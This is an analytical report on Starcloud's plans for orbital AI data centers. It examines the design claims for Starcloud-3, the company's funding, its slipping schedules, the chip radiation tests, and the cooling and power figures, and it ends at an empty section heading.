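# Starcloud-3 and Starcloud's plan for larger data centers in orbit

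## Starcloud and the idea of computing in orbit

An orbital data center is one or more satellites whose main purpose is to run computing hardware for paying users. Starcloud, a company in Redmond, Washington, wants to build them on a very large scale, mainly to run artificial intelligence. By December 2026 it had flown one small satellite. It has asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite systems, for permission to operate up to 88,000. Most of the plan depends on the three-ton Starcloud-3, a spacecraft that has not yet flown, and on Starship, the very large rocket SpaceX is developing and intends to make fully reusable.

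Philip Johnston, Ezra Feilden and Adi Oltean founded Starcloud in January 2024, according to GeekWire, and called it Lumen Orbit until 2025. Johnston, the chief executive, had worked at the consultancy McKinsey on satellite projects for national space agencies. Feilden, the chief technology officer, had spent a decade designing satellites, specializing in parts that unfold in space. Oltean, the chief engineer, came from the network team of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and before that had put large language models onto Microsoft's computing clusters. The founders described their backgrounds in a launch post published through Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator Starcloud went through. In the same post, they planned a first launch for May 2025 and a second for the latter half of 2026. The first satellite went up in November 2025, and the second is now due in 2027.

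Johnston traces the idea to a weekend trip to SpaceX's Starship site in Texas. In *Greetings, Earthlings*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he recalled that he and Feilden first looked at space-based solar power, an old proposal for satellites to collect sunlight and beam the energy to the ground. Most of the energy is lost in transmission. But many new power projects on Earth were being built to supply data centers anyway, so the two decided to put the data center in orbit and use the power there.

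### The shortage of power on the ground

Operators measure a data center's size by its electrical power. An average American home draws a little over one kilowatt across the year. A modern AI rack is a cabinet of tightly linked chips, and *Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024), Starcloud's founding white paper, puts one of Nvidia's at 120 kilowatts. A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, enough for about eight of those racks. The white paper puts a large data center in 2024 at 100 megawatts, with some plans approaching a gigawatt, which is a thousand megawatts and about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

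Starcloud-3, at 200 kilowatts, would power fewer than two such racks. Deutscher (2026), in *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*, compared its power to that used by a few dozen homes, but at average American consumption it would supply about 170. The company therefore needs many satellites. All 88,000, at 200 kilowatts each, would provide 17.6 gigawatts, though Starcloud gives the total as 20. For comparison, The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres* put the whole Starlink network of 10,000 satellites at around 200 megawatts, and the data centers under construction in the United States at over 25 gigawatts.

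Starcloud says it solves the problem of how long it takes to add power on the ground. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that a new 100-megawatt energy project faces five to ten years of permitting alone, particularly in North America. In its March 2026 funding announcement, Starcloud (2026) gave a lower figure of up to five years to permit and build new data centers and energy projects. Starcloud gave no source for either figure, but demand for power and public opposition to data centers are real pressures. American data centers may need more than 100 gigawatts by 2035, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). In a spring 2026 Gallup poll, about 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near them, according to Payload's *Starcloud Announces $250M Series A Extension*.

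Instead of going to orbit, a developer who cannot get a grid connection can pay more to build solar panels and batteries beside the data center. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* takes that off-grid option as its starting point. Starcloud therefore has to compete with solar farms in the desert as well as with waiting for a grid connection. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company might eventually pursue satellites but that he wasn't "betting on that".

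### Sunlight, heat and radiation

Most satellites in low orbit pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit. A satellite in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit mostly avoids the shadow because it travels nearly over the poles, above the line between day and night, with the Sun always off to one side. Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the bulge's gravity rotates the orbital plane once a year, so the plane keeps facing the Sun as Earth moves.

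A satellite in this orbit stays in sunlight all year only if it is high enough, although Johnston described the sunlight as continuous in an interview for McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum altitude at about 1,600 kilometers. A lower satellite has an eclipse season, when it must either draw on a battery or pause its work. Radiation is stronger at higher altitudes, however. Bargatin and colleagues estimated a yearly dose at 1,600 kilometers more than six times the one Google's researchers expect for the lower orbit they are considering, though the two groups assumed different shielding.

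A solar panel produces far more energy in this orbit than on the ground. Feilden and colleagues reasoned that it would work at over 95% of its capacity across the year, against a median of 24% for American solar farms, and that sunlight is about 40% stronger above the atmosphere. Together, these figures give a little over five times the energy per panel. Johnston now says eight times. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's orbital project, also gives a figure of up to eight times, relative to a panel on the ground at mid-latitude. Five times is the better figure for comparison with a good American solar farm.

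Nearly all the electricity a chip consumes turns into heat, and in orbit there is no air or water to carry the heat off. A spacecraft can lose heat continuously only by radiating it as infrared light, so it pumps fluid past the chips and out to a large panel called a radiator. Feilden and colleagues calculated that one square meter of radiator at 20°C, radiating from both faces, sheds a net 633 watts after subtracting the sunlight and earthlight it absorbs. (This is slightly too high, because they assumed the panel reflects Earth's infrared as well as it reflects sunlight, but a surface that emits infrared strongly also absorbs it strongly.) At 633 watts per square meter, a single 120-kilowatt rack needs about 190 square meters of radiator, roughly the area of a singles tennis court.

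The heat a surface emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a radiator at 60°C emits about two-thirds more than one at 20°C. Designers therefore want hot radiators, but chips that run hot wear out sooner, and a heat pump that raises the radiator's temperature above the chips' uses some of the power. The founders' launch post listed "passive cooling" as one of the attractions of space, but in 2026 Johnston told Sequoia Capital that heat took up about 70% of the company's engineering time.

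The remaining 30% went on making chips reliable under radiation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe two kinds of damage caused by fast particles from the Sun and deep space. Over years, charge builds up in a chip's insulating layers and degrades it. A single particle can also flip a bit at any moment, turning a stored 0 into a 1, sometimes without any sign of an error. Space engineers traditionally use radiation-hardened chips, but Johnston says the best commercial chips have at least 100 times as much computing power. Starcloud flies commercial chips and relies on shielding, testing and software.

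### From training to inference

To train an AI model, a large number of chips adjust the model's internal numbers together, constantly exchanging results, often for weeks. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Inference is easier than training to divide among separate satellites because one machine can handle a request without waiting on thousands of others. A flipped bit during inference may spoil one answer, but during training it can corrupt the model itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought the error rate in their tests was probably acceptable for inference and left training for further study.

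Starcloud first planned to train AI models in orbit. Its white paper mentions training in the title and describes a single 5-gigawatt structure with all its computers within a few hundred meters of one another. Johnston has since dropped training as a first step. He told Sequoia Capital that to train a leading model in orbit, a company would need to match the largest data center on Earth, perhaps 300 megawatts at the time. By the time anyone had docked together that much hardware, he said, the largest on Earth would probably be at three gigawatts. He also expects training to shrink to less than 1% of AI work. He said the early video of a giant assembled structure was partly meant to stop critics from saying that training in space was impossible.

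Starcloud's 2026 business plan is therefore to sell inference. Johnston says the round trip to the satellites would take under 50 milliseconds, as on Starlink, which is fast enough for chat, voice agents or video generation but too slow for high-frequency trading. He expects the first customers to be operators of other spacecraft, who would pay more than users on the ground to have data processed in orbit. He hopes to sell later to hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large cloud data centers.

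### Four designs, one of them flown

SpaceNews' *Starcloud achieves unicorn status with $170 million raise for orbital data centers* gives the masses of the first three designs below and the power of the second and third. The figures for Starcloud-4 come from the 2024 white paper, whose design closely resembles what the company now calls Starcloud-4.

| Design | Power | Mass | Rocket | Status, December 2026 |
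|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | about 1 kW | 60 kg | Falcon 9, shared flight | **Flown**, November 2025 |
| Starcloud-2 | about 8 kW | 450 kg | Falcon 9, shared flight | Not flown; two booked for 2027 |
| Starcloud-3 | about 200 kW | 3 tons | Starship | Not flown; in development for 2028 or later |
| Starcloud-4 | 5 GW | up to about 20,000 tons | Starship or similar | Not flown; concept only |

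Starcloud-1 carried an Nvidia H100, a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work) of the grade used in data centers on the ground. The company used it to train a small model and run a larger one. Johnston told McKinsey that calling the satellite a data center is "a stretch". He has given different figures for its power. He told McKinsey it was roughly one kilowatt, but he told SpaceNews that Starcloud-2 would have 8 kilowatts, around 100 times more than Starcloud-1, which implies about 80 watts for the earlier satellite. Both could be true if the panels supply 80 watts on average and the computer draws a kilowatt in bursts.

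*Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026) reports the two bookings for Starcloud-2. Starcloud-3's rocket, Starship, is still in testing. SpaceX caught one returning from orbit for the first time on November 14, 2026, according to *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time* (Jewett, 2026). The mass of Starcloud-4 is only an upper bound, based on the white paper's count of fewer than 100 flights for the computers and a similar number for the panels and radiators, at 100 tons a flight. Outside this sequence, Starcloud has a prototype payload due to ride to lunar orbit in 2028 on a spacecraft built by Firefly Aerospace, according to *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (Boyle, 2026).

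In March 2026 Johnston told GeekWire that Starcloud was two years ahead in data on how such chips behave in orbit. Rivals now seem to have narrowed that lead. Google launched a prototype with four of its own AI chips on October 1, 2026, eleven months after Starcloud-1, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*. A Chinese group operates 12 satellites and has run one of Alibaba's models on them, according to Forethought. SpaceX is the most awkward rival because Starcloud depends on it for launches. On November 25, 2026, the FCC approved SpaceX's plan for a million data-center satellites, as Jewett (2026) reported in *FCC Approves SpaceX’s 1-Million Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

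### The two funding rounds of 2026

On March 30, 2026, Starcloud announced that it had raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion. The investment firm Benchmark led the first part of the round, with EQT Ventures taking part, and the two firms led the second part together. EQT Ventures' parent group owns more than 70 data centers on the ground. The round brought the total Starcloud had raised since 2024 to $200 million. Starcloud said it would use the money to design and build Starcloud-3, set up a factory, hire staff and buy future launches. Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Starcloud, confirmed the amount, the valuation and the lead investors.

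Within about a month the company was telling investors that it was in talks to raise at least $200 million more at a valuation of around $2.2 billion, Wayt and Hornstein reported in *Starcloud in Talks for $2.2 Billion Valuation as SpaceX Stirs Interest*. On August 21 it announced that it had raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion, including the new money. Manhattan West, an investment firm that had joined the March round, led this one, and Nvidia and Cisco Investments were new investors. According to the release, which StorageNewsletter ran as *Starcloud Raises $250 Million at $2.3 Billion Valuation to Scale AI* (2026), Starcloud had raised $450 million in total and planned to spend the new funds on manufacturing capacity, engineering work with Nvidia and future launches.

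Starcloud's valuation doubled in under five months, although the company launched nothing in that time and the date for Starcloud-2 slipped from October 2026 into 2027. Payload quoted Johnston as saying that Nvidia wanted to see the data from Starcloud-1 first and then did more technical checking than any of the venture firms. That is some evidence in Starcloud's favor. But Nvidia also makes the chips these satellites would carry and is developing a module for use in space, so it has reasons to back the company even if computing in orbit never becomes cheaper than computing on the ground.

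### Evidence that bears on the plan

Investment in Starcloud is weak evidence about the physics or cost of its plan, and better evidence exists. Company statements show what Starcloud intends, and differences between the numbers given in interviews show which parts of the design are still changing. Telemetry from Starcloud-1 and tests in particle beams and vacuum chambers help show whether commercial chips and lightweight radiators can survive. Engineering calculations can test whether a 200-kilowatt satellite can weigh only three tons. Signed contracts, factory work and Starship's flight record help show whether anyone can build and launch the satellites in quantity, and cost models help show whether customers would then prefer them to data centers on the ground. The two largest versions of the plan have no hardware to examine, since the constellation of 88,000 satellites exists only as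 an FCC application and the gigawatt structure only as design studies.

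## What Starcloud has said about Starcloud-3

Most public information about Starcloud-3 comes from interviews with Johnston. His figures are design targets, not measurements of a finished spacecraft, and one satellite may not meet all of them at the same time. In March 2026, Johnston told SpaceNews that the company had welded a Starcloud-3 chassis.

Johnston describes a simple design made up of solar panels, radiators, chips and two optical terminals, which exchange data with other satellites by laser. Other companies' broadband satellites would relay the data, so Starcloud-3 wouldn't need the antennas that make up much of a Starlink satellite's mass and cost. He told Sequoia Capital that it would carry only one reaction wheel, a motorized flywheel that turns a satellite, while most satellites have at least three. Starcloud-3 would be very long, and gravity would keep it upright by pulling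 slightly harder on its lower end. Its small batteries would only smooth the power supply from the panels to the chips. Nobody would repair the satellite, so Starcloud would fit more solar panels than it needs at first and use software to route work around failed parts. After five or six years, about the useful life of the chips, Starcloud would bring the satellite down to burn up.

Starcloud-3 also has to fit the dispenser that SpaceX built to deploy Starlink satellites from Starship. The dispenser holds satellites in a stack and pushes them out through a narrow slot, so people in the industry call it the "Pez dispenser". The dispenser limits the size and mass of each satellite.

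### Power, mass and launch date

The earliest figures come from TBPN Digest's *Star Cloud founder defends space-based GPU compute* (2025), which summarizes an interview Johnston gave days before Starcloud-1 flew. He gave different figures in December 2025 to GeekWire and in a podcast interview, MCJ's *AI Hits a Power Wall. Starcloud Launches Data Centers Into Orbit* (2026). The 2026 figures come from the March funding coverage, his interviews with Sequoia Capital and McKinsey, and SpaceNews' *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*, an interview published in May. The last column gives specific power, the electrical power per kilogram of spacecraft, calculated from the other figures.

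| Date | Source | Power | Mass | Launch | Specific power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TBPN Digest | at least 100 kW | about 4 tons | 2027 | 25 W/kg |
| December 2025 | GeekWire | 100 kW | about 2 tons | no date | 50 W/kg |
| March 2026 | SpaceNews | 200 kW | 3 tons | mid- to late 2028 | 67 W/kg |
| 2026, month unknown | Sequoia Capital | about 200 kW | about 3 tons | mid- to late 2028 | 67 W/kg |
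| 2026, month unknown | McKinsey | about 200 kW | about 3 tons | 2028, perhaps 2029 or 2030 | 67 W/kg |
| May 2026 | SpaceNews | 200 kW | 3 tons | "probably 2029 or 2030" | 67 W/kg |
| August 2026 | Deutscher | 200 kW | not given | no date | n/a |

The launch dates depend on when SpaceX starts selling space on Starship. In October 2025 Johnston expected the first commercial launches within 18 months, or by about April 2027. In March 2026 he expected commercial access in 2028 or 2029, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation*. By May he expected it in 2029 or 2030, so the date for Starcloud-3 had slipped by two or three years in seven months.

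Johnston's May estimate is later than his own reasoning implies. He expected Starship to deploy its first Starlink V3 satellites, which are larger than the current ones, at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Commercial payloads would follow 18 to 24 months later, between mid-2028 and early 2029. He may have allowed for delays, or for other customers going first. Hill reported in *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue* (2026) that Starship deployed 26 V3 satellites on September 28, 2026. By Johnston's reasoning, the first commercial payloads would then launch between March and September 2028.

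Starcloud has not committed to that window. In its August funding release, which StorageNewsletter edited and published as *Starcloud Raises $250 Million at $2.3 Billion Valuation* (2026), the company described work on production lines for Starcloud-3 but gave no launch date. Payload reported that Starcloud hopes to fly Nvidia's new computing module for space in late 2028, though Nvidia still has to build the chip. Late 2028 looks like the earliest plausible date for Starcloud-3, but 2029 or 2030 seems more likely given how far the schedule has already slipped.

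### More power from each kilogram

Specific power matters because Starcloud will pay for launches by the kilogram, and the amount of computing it can sell depends on how much power it has. On Johnston's figures, specific power rose from 25 to 67 watts per kilogram in five months, a factor of 2.7. The 25 is the least certain number in the table because it comes from a summary of the interview, not a transcript. If the four-ton figure was a mistake, the rise was only from 50 to 67.

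Even that smaller step is demanding, because the design gained 100 kilowatts but only one ton between December and March, so the added equipment would have to deliver 100 watts per kilogram. A likely explanation is that the March figures are based on lighter panels, radiators or computers than the December figures were. A less likely one is that some parts weigh the same whatever the power. If those parts weighed one ton and everything else weighed ten kilograms per kilowatt, a 100-kilowatt satellite would weigh two tons and a 200-kilowatt one would weigh three. But a ton is a lot for fixed parts on a satellite that Johnston describes as little more than panels, radiators and chips, all of which grow with the power.

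Johnston hasn't said which of them became lighter. He told SpaceNews in May that Starcloud's radiator has about a tenth of the mass per watt of the International Space Station's, but he had already said this in October 2025, when the satellite was supposed to weigh four tons. Starcloud also cut the mass of the H100 unit on its first satellite by 80% by removing the casing, the heat sinks and the AC-to-DC converter, but that work predates every figure in the table.

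The solar panels might account for some of the saving. Johnston told MCJ that at an altitude of about 1,200 kilometers, where he expected constant sunlight, the panels would probably need cover glass to protect them from radiation. He said a much thinner film would be enough at lower altitudes. A lower orbit would therefore save weight, but the panels would spend some time in Earth's shadow.

It is also unclear what the numbers include. The 200 kilowatts could be the power the panels produce or the power that reaches the chips after the pumps and power electronics use some of it. The three tons may or may not include chips that customers supply. Either difference could alter the specific power by more than the change from December to March.

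In December, Johnston assumed that Starship would carry 50 satellites per flight, for a total of five megawatts. At two tons each, they would weigh 100 tons, the payload the founders assumed for Starship in their 2024 white paper. He still says 50 per flight, now for ten megawatts, but the larger satellites weigh three tons each, so Starship would have to lift 150 tons. If it can lift only 100 tons, it can carry 33 of them, for 6.6 megawatts.

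He has also changed his mind about the size limit. In December he told MCJ that the dispenser would cap each satellite's power at a figure that appears in the transcript as "1150 kilowatts". He almost certainly said 100 to 150, because he then gave a total of five megawatts per launch. Three and a half months later the target was 200 kilowatts. He had described the panels of the 100-kilowatt version as slightly larger than a tennis court, and he told McKinsey that Starcloud-3 might need several courts' worth. Those descriptions are consistent with the power, since ordinary silicon cells turn about a fifth of sunlight into electricity and 200 kilowatts therefore takes roughly 735 square meters, or nearly three doubles courts. The harder problem is folding twice the panel area of the 100-kilowatt version, and the radiators to match, into the same dispenser slot.

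### Starcloud-2 and the hundredfold increase

Starcloud-2 is much closer to flight, and its schedule gives some idea of how reliable the company's dates are. In July 2025, Starcloud promised on its website that the satellite would be "fully operational" by 2026. Johnston gave October 2026 as the launch date in both October and December 2025, and the date was unchanged in the March 2026 funding coverage. At a SpaceNews event that spring, he said the launch was eight months away, or around the end of the year. Dina reported that by August the company had booked two Starcloud-2 satellites on shared flights in 2027. In their launch post for Y Combinator, the founders had promised a larger satellite every year until they reached gigawatt scale, but Starcloud launched one in 2025 and none in 2026.

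Johnston's figures for Starcloud-2's power have varied less. He said about ten kilowatts in October and December 2025, eight in March and May 2026, and ten again to McKinsey. By August, the figure for the booked satellites was eight. At 450 kilograms, eight kilowatts is 18 watts per kilogram and ten is 22. In March he said Starcloud-2 would generate eight kilowatts, and ten could be the most it can draw with help from its batteries. He hasn't confirmed this, and he may be rounding.

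In his MCJ interview, Johnston said that one kilowatt is Starcloud-1's peak draw and that the satellite runs on batteries "a lot of the time". This explains how it can be a one-kilowatt satellite when Starcloud-2 is supposed to generate 100 times as much power. If Starcloud-1's panels supply 80 watts on average, it can run at one kilowatt for at most two hours a day.

Its cooling has a similar limit. Starcloud surrounded the electronics with a material that absorbs heat by melting, and Johnston told Sequoia Capital that this arrangement couldn't run continuously. Computing also increases much less than power generation from Starcloud-1 to Starcloud-2. TBPN Digest reports a tenfold increase in computing, which matches the rise in peak power from one kilowatt to ten.

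Johnston considers the term "data center" "a stretch" for Starcloud-1. He told McKinsey that with Starcloud-2, the company could plausibly argue that it has part of a data center in space. Only Starcloud-3, which has not yet launched, would in effect be a data center.

He also told Sequoia Capital that going from the second satellite to the third is "pretty simple" and mostly a matter of scaling up the cooling system. But by the company's figures, Starcloud-3 has 25 times the power of Starcloud-2 and less than seven times the mass. A successful flight of Starcloud-2 would show that a large folding radiator works in orbit, but not that Starcloud can build a whole satellite with nearly four times the power per kilogram.

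### First other spacecraft, then the ground

Johnston describes the business in two stages. Starcloud will first sell computing to the operators of other spacecraft, especially military and Earth-observation satellites. Once Starship is cheap enough, Starcloud will compete with data centers on the ground on the cost of energy. He told MCJ that the second stage would come in about three years, which would mean the end of 2028. In May 2026 he told SpaceNews that data centers in orbit would become cheaper than those on the ground within the next five years.

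The first stage depends on data being hard to get down from orbit. Johnston's example is a radar satellite that collects five gigabytes of data a second but can send down only about one gigabit a second, and only while it passes over a ground station. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so each second of observation takes about 40 seconds to transmit. He says operators discard or never use 90% of what such satellites collect. They could instead send the raw data by laser to a Starcloud satellite, which would run an AI model on it and send down only the result, such as the position of a ship in the Taiwan Strait.

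Johnston says an hour of GPU time on this service costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as an hour on the ground. He told SpaceNews in March that fees for hosted payloads, which are other organizations' equipment carried on Starcloud-2, covered the whole cost of developing the satellite. But he also says the market for this service is much smaller than the market for computing on the ground. The high prices are weak evidence about the second stage, because a military customer that needs an answer within minutes isn't choosing between Starcloud and a data center in Virginia.

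In the second stage, Starcloud would mostly stop selling computing and instead sell what Johnston calls a "box", with power, cooling and a data connection. Customers would install their own chips and sell access to them. He compares this to Equinix, which rents out space and power in its data centers on the ground. The chips are the most expensive part of the system, so Starcloud would much rather have someone else finance them. Johnston concedes that nobody will trust the company with their chips until it has shown a few times that the satellites work, so it will probably have to act as a cloud provider at first.

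SpaceX would still have lower costs because it owns the rockets, but Johnston expects Starcloud to undercut every hyperscaler. The second stage depends on a launch price of about $500 per kilogram. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud is "a terrible business" for anyone who doubts that launch costs will fall. He told MCJ that it would also fail if energy on the ground became ten times cheaper for decades, and that it would have little purpose if demand for new data centers disappeared.

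If Starship is late, Johnston plans to stay in the first stage for longer. He told SpaceNews in March that until Starship flies, "we can basically tread water" by launching more Starcloud-2 satellites on SpaceX's Falcon 9. He thought the company could do this even if Starship slipped by two or three years. That fallback has since become weaker, because Falcon 9 is due to retire in 2028, according to Dina, and Payload reported in August that SpaceX had paused new bookings for shared flights. If Starcloud-3 can't fly until 2029 or 2030, Starcloud may need another company's rocket to keep selling to other spacecraft in the meantime.

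### The ten-year forecast

Johnston expects most of the world's new computing capacity to go into orbit within about ten years, though his wording varies between interviews. He said "most" to MCJ and McKinsey, but told Sequoia Capital it would be at least half within five to ten years. In The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week*, he predicted that "almost all new data centers" would be in space in ten years, with the full transition taking about 20. He puts the spending at around $1 trillion a year.

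He argues that each new data center on Earth makes the next one more expensive, because developers use the easiest sites for energy projects first, while satellites get cheaper as factories and rockets become more efficient with volume. At some point, he argues, the two costs will cross. This is a reasonable argument about the direction of costs, though solar panels and batteries for use on the ground also get cheaper with volume, and it doesn't establish when the costs will cross.

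The figures in his forecast are inconsistent. In December 2025 he told MCJ that production would reach at least tens of gigawatts a year within five years, and probably hundreds within ten, but that data centers in space would then still be perhaps less than 1% of the total. Five years at 20 gigawatts a year would put 100 gigawatts in orbit. For that to be 1% of the total, the world's data centers would have to draw 10,000 gigawatts, almost three times the average output of all the world's power plants today.

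The number of launches is just as hard to reconcile with his schedule. In March 2026 SpaceNews described a plan to launch hundreds of satellites a month, adding tens of gigawatts a year. Even 900 satellites a month, at 200 kilowatts each, would add only about two gigawatts a year. Johnston's remarks to Sequoia Capital make more sense if he meant hundreds of Starship flights a month rather than satellites, since 100 flights with ten megawatts each would carry one gigawatt. Dina reported an aim of 100 satellites a week, or about one gigawatt a year.

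If each Starship flight carried ten megawatts, launching even ten gigawatts a year would take 1,000 flights, or nearly three a day. In December 2025, Johnston expected the industry to pass that rate by the end of 2030. By May 2026, he thought Starship might carry its first commercial payload in 2030.

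## Flight and laboratory tests

Starcloud's forecasts involve thousands of launches, but so far it has flown one 60-kilogram satellite, run four rounds of particle-beam tests and done some work on a radiator in vacuum chambers. These tests are fairly good evidence that a commercial AI chip can work in low orbit for a few months, but much weaker evidence that about a hundred such chips could run at full power for five years, as Starcloud-3 would require.

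### Starcloud-1 in orbit

SpaceX launched Starcloud-1 on November 2, 2025. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2025) compared its size to that of a dorm-room refrigerator. Its main aim was to test whether a powerful GPU could work reliably in a vacuum, under radiation and through repeated heating and cooling. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the satellite carries five Nvidia GPUs, though the H100 gets most of the press coverage.

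In December 2025 Starcloud announced that it had used the H100 to train NanoGPT, a small language model, on the complete works of Shakespeare. GeekWire printed a sample of the output: "They can it like you from me speak." The garbled English isn't a sign of faulty hardware, because a model this small writes like that on Earth too. The run showed that the chip, its memory and its power supply could handle a heavy load without crashing, but it may have lasted only minutes, which is long enough to train a small Shakespeare model on a modern data-center GPU. A stricter test would repeat the run on Earth from the same starting numbers and compare the two finished models digit by digit, which could expose errors that didn't cause a crash.

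The satellite also ran a Google model that Starcloud calls "a version of Gemini" on its website, but GeekWire identified it as Gemma. Gemma is a family of smaller models that Google built with the same technology as Gemini, its main line, and lets anyone download. A Gemma model can fit in the memory of a single GPU, while the largest models need many GPUs exchanging data at high speed. Starcloud-1 therefore didn't test the kind of inference that hyperscalers would want from Starcloud-3.

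The most practical work has been analyzing radar images from Capella Space, whose satellites can take them through cloud and at night. Starcloud planned this work for 2026, and by March The Next Web reported that Starcloud's satellite was processing Capella's data, which it called the first commercial use. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud-1 was also already running workloads for military customers. Neither GeekWire nor The Next Web reported how the radar data reached the satellite. If Starcloud sent it up from the ground, the work tested the analysis but not the direct link between satellites that would make the service worth paying for.

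### Running time and failures

A few months after launch, Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the H100 had had no problems that required a restart. Starcloud's August funding release, as published by StorageNewsletter, called the H100's deployment successful but gave no running hours or error counts. Most of what Starcloud has made public about the flight is a list of completed tasks and Johnston's remarks in interviews. He told SpaceNews that the company has "an enormous amount of telemetry", which would be much better evidence if outsiders could examine it.

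The H100 has probably spent little time at full power. Starcloud-1's panels seem to allow at most two hours of full power a day, or about 700 hours a year, though the chip could run lighter loads for longer. Starcloud-3's chips would run for about 44,000 hours over five years. Radiation reaches a chip whether or not it is running, so the flight tests radiation damage better than it tests wear from heat.

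One of the five GPUs, an Nvidia A6000, failed during launch, according to The Next Web. The timing suggests that vibration or shock caused the failure rather than radiation, and better mounting might prevent it. Johnston also told Sequoia Capital that the power delivery and the solid-state drives may need more attention. Nobody will repair Starcloud-3, so if the drive that holds a GPU's model or the converter that powers it fails, the GPU becomes useless too.

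One H100 can't show that chips are as reliable in orbit as on Earth. Even if chips in orbit lasted only four months on average, about one in 20 would still be working after a year, assuming they failed at random. Johnston considers the failure rate probably the most important risk that few people discuss. He said a rate "10 percent higher" than on Earth would cancel the energy savings.

He could have meant that the failure rate would be ten percentage points higher in orbit than on the ground, or that it would be a tenth higher. Suppose 5% of the chips in a data center on the ground fail each year. Ten percentage points more would make the rate in orbit 15%, and Starcloud would need to fly only about 40 chips for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A tenth more would make the rate 5.5%, and Starcloud would need to fly about 12,000 chips. A single Starcloud-3 with 100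 GPUs could detect the first difference, but detecting the second would take about 120 such satellites. Customers would have to put their chips on the early satellites before anyone knew the failure rate precisely.

### Particle beams

Starcloud also tested its chips on the ground. Johnston told Sequoia Capital about two rounds of proton tests at a cyclotron (a type of particle accelerator) in Knoxville, Tennessee, and one round with heavy ions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. In the interview that SpaceNews published in May 2026, he said there were three rounds at Knoxville. He said 24 hours of testing can simulate five years of radiation in orbit.

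Tests with protons and tests with heavy ions reveal different problems. Protons make up most of the fast, heavy particles that reach a satellite in low orbit. Heavy ions, the nuclei of elements such as iron, are much rarer, but each one is more likely to flip a bit because it leaves a dense trail of electric charge through the chip. The flip doesn't harm the memory cell, and software can write the correct value back if it detects the error. A heavy ion can also set off a short circuit that burns out part of the chip unless the satellite cuts the power quickly.

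Cumulative damage comes from charge building up in the insulating layers, and it is permanent or nearly so. It gradually shifts the voltage at which the transistors switch, so the chip starts to leak current and make errors, and eventually stops working.

Shielding helps mostly with cumulative damage. A few millimeters of aluminum stops many of the slower particles that cause it, but the fastest protons and heavy ions pass through any shield light enough to launch. The chips will therefore still have bit flips, and the software has to deal with them. The usual defense is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to find and repair a single wrong one. A computer can also repeat a calculation and compare the answers, or restart from a saved copy. Johnston told McKinsey that if a whole satellite fails, Starcloud would send its work to another one.

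Johnston also argues that AI work tolerates errors. He told Sequoia Capital that a chatbot asked twice for a poem about space will write two different poems of equal quality, so a flipped bit usually doesn't affect the quality of the output. This is true of many flips but not all. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, flipping the least significant bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, which hardly matters. Flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to more than 10 to the power of 38. If the number is part of the stored model, every later answer may suffer until the software reloads it. Some tasks also tolerate less random variation than writing a poem does. One of Starcloud's first products is supposed to find ships in radar images, where such variation could put a ship in the wrong position.

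When Sequoia Capital's interviewers asked whether anything in the tests had surprised him, Johnston said a few things had but that the findings were "core IP". He didn't give the altitude or shielding thickness used for his five-year dose, and both greatly affect the dose. A day in a beam is also an imperfect substitute for five years in orbit, because some radiation damage heals over time, some appears only slowly, and the beam doesn't reproduce years of heating and cooling.

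Google's researchers published more detail in their 2025 paper on the company's orbital project. They put one of Google's AI chips in a proton beam, and its memory began to malfunction at nearly three times the dose they expected a shielded chip to receive over five years in orbit. The chip had not failed permanently at 20 times the expected dose. These results make Starcloud's claims about radiation more believable, although they apply to a different chip and to the lower orbit Google proposes.

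### The folding radiator

Starcloud has much less flight experience with cooling, because the melting material that cooled Starcloud-1 works only in short bursts. Starcloud-2 will pump liquid past custom heat sinks beside the GPUs and out to a large radiator that unfolds after launch. Johnston told SpaceNews that this radiator costs about a hundredth as much per watt as the International Space Station's radiators, in addition to the tenfold saving in mass per watt.

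The station's radiators are easy to improve on. NASA designed them decades ago for a crewed outpost, built only a few and expected them to last for many years. They also run at temperatures not far above freezing. A surface at 60°C emits just over twice as much heat, so part of the tenfold improvement in mass could come from running hotter rather than from building lighter panels. Johnston didn't give the temperature for his comparison or say whether the mass includes the pumps, pipes and liquid. The hundredfold saving in cost is plausible for mass-produced radiators, but Starcloud has yet to build these in quantity.

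He told Sequoia Capital that the radiator had worked in thermal and vacuum chambers. In May 2026 he described it to SpaceNews as designed, mocked up and in testing. The people working on it include an engineer who designed the cooling system of NASA's Europa Clipper, a large probe now on its way to Jupiter, and another who was lead thermal engineer on Amazon's satellite internet network.

A vacuum chamber test can show how much heat the radiator sheds and whether it leaks, but the chamber has gravity. Engineers have to support a large, thin panel as it unfolds, and the supports can hide a hinge that would stick or a panel that would swing too far in orbit. The chamber also lacks the tiny meteoroids and debris that will hit the radiator over five years in orbit. A puncture in the wrong place could drain the radiator unless the design splits the coolant into separate loops with valves between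 them.

### What Starcloud-2 would add

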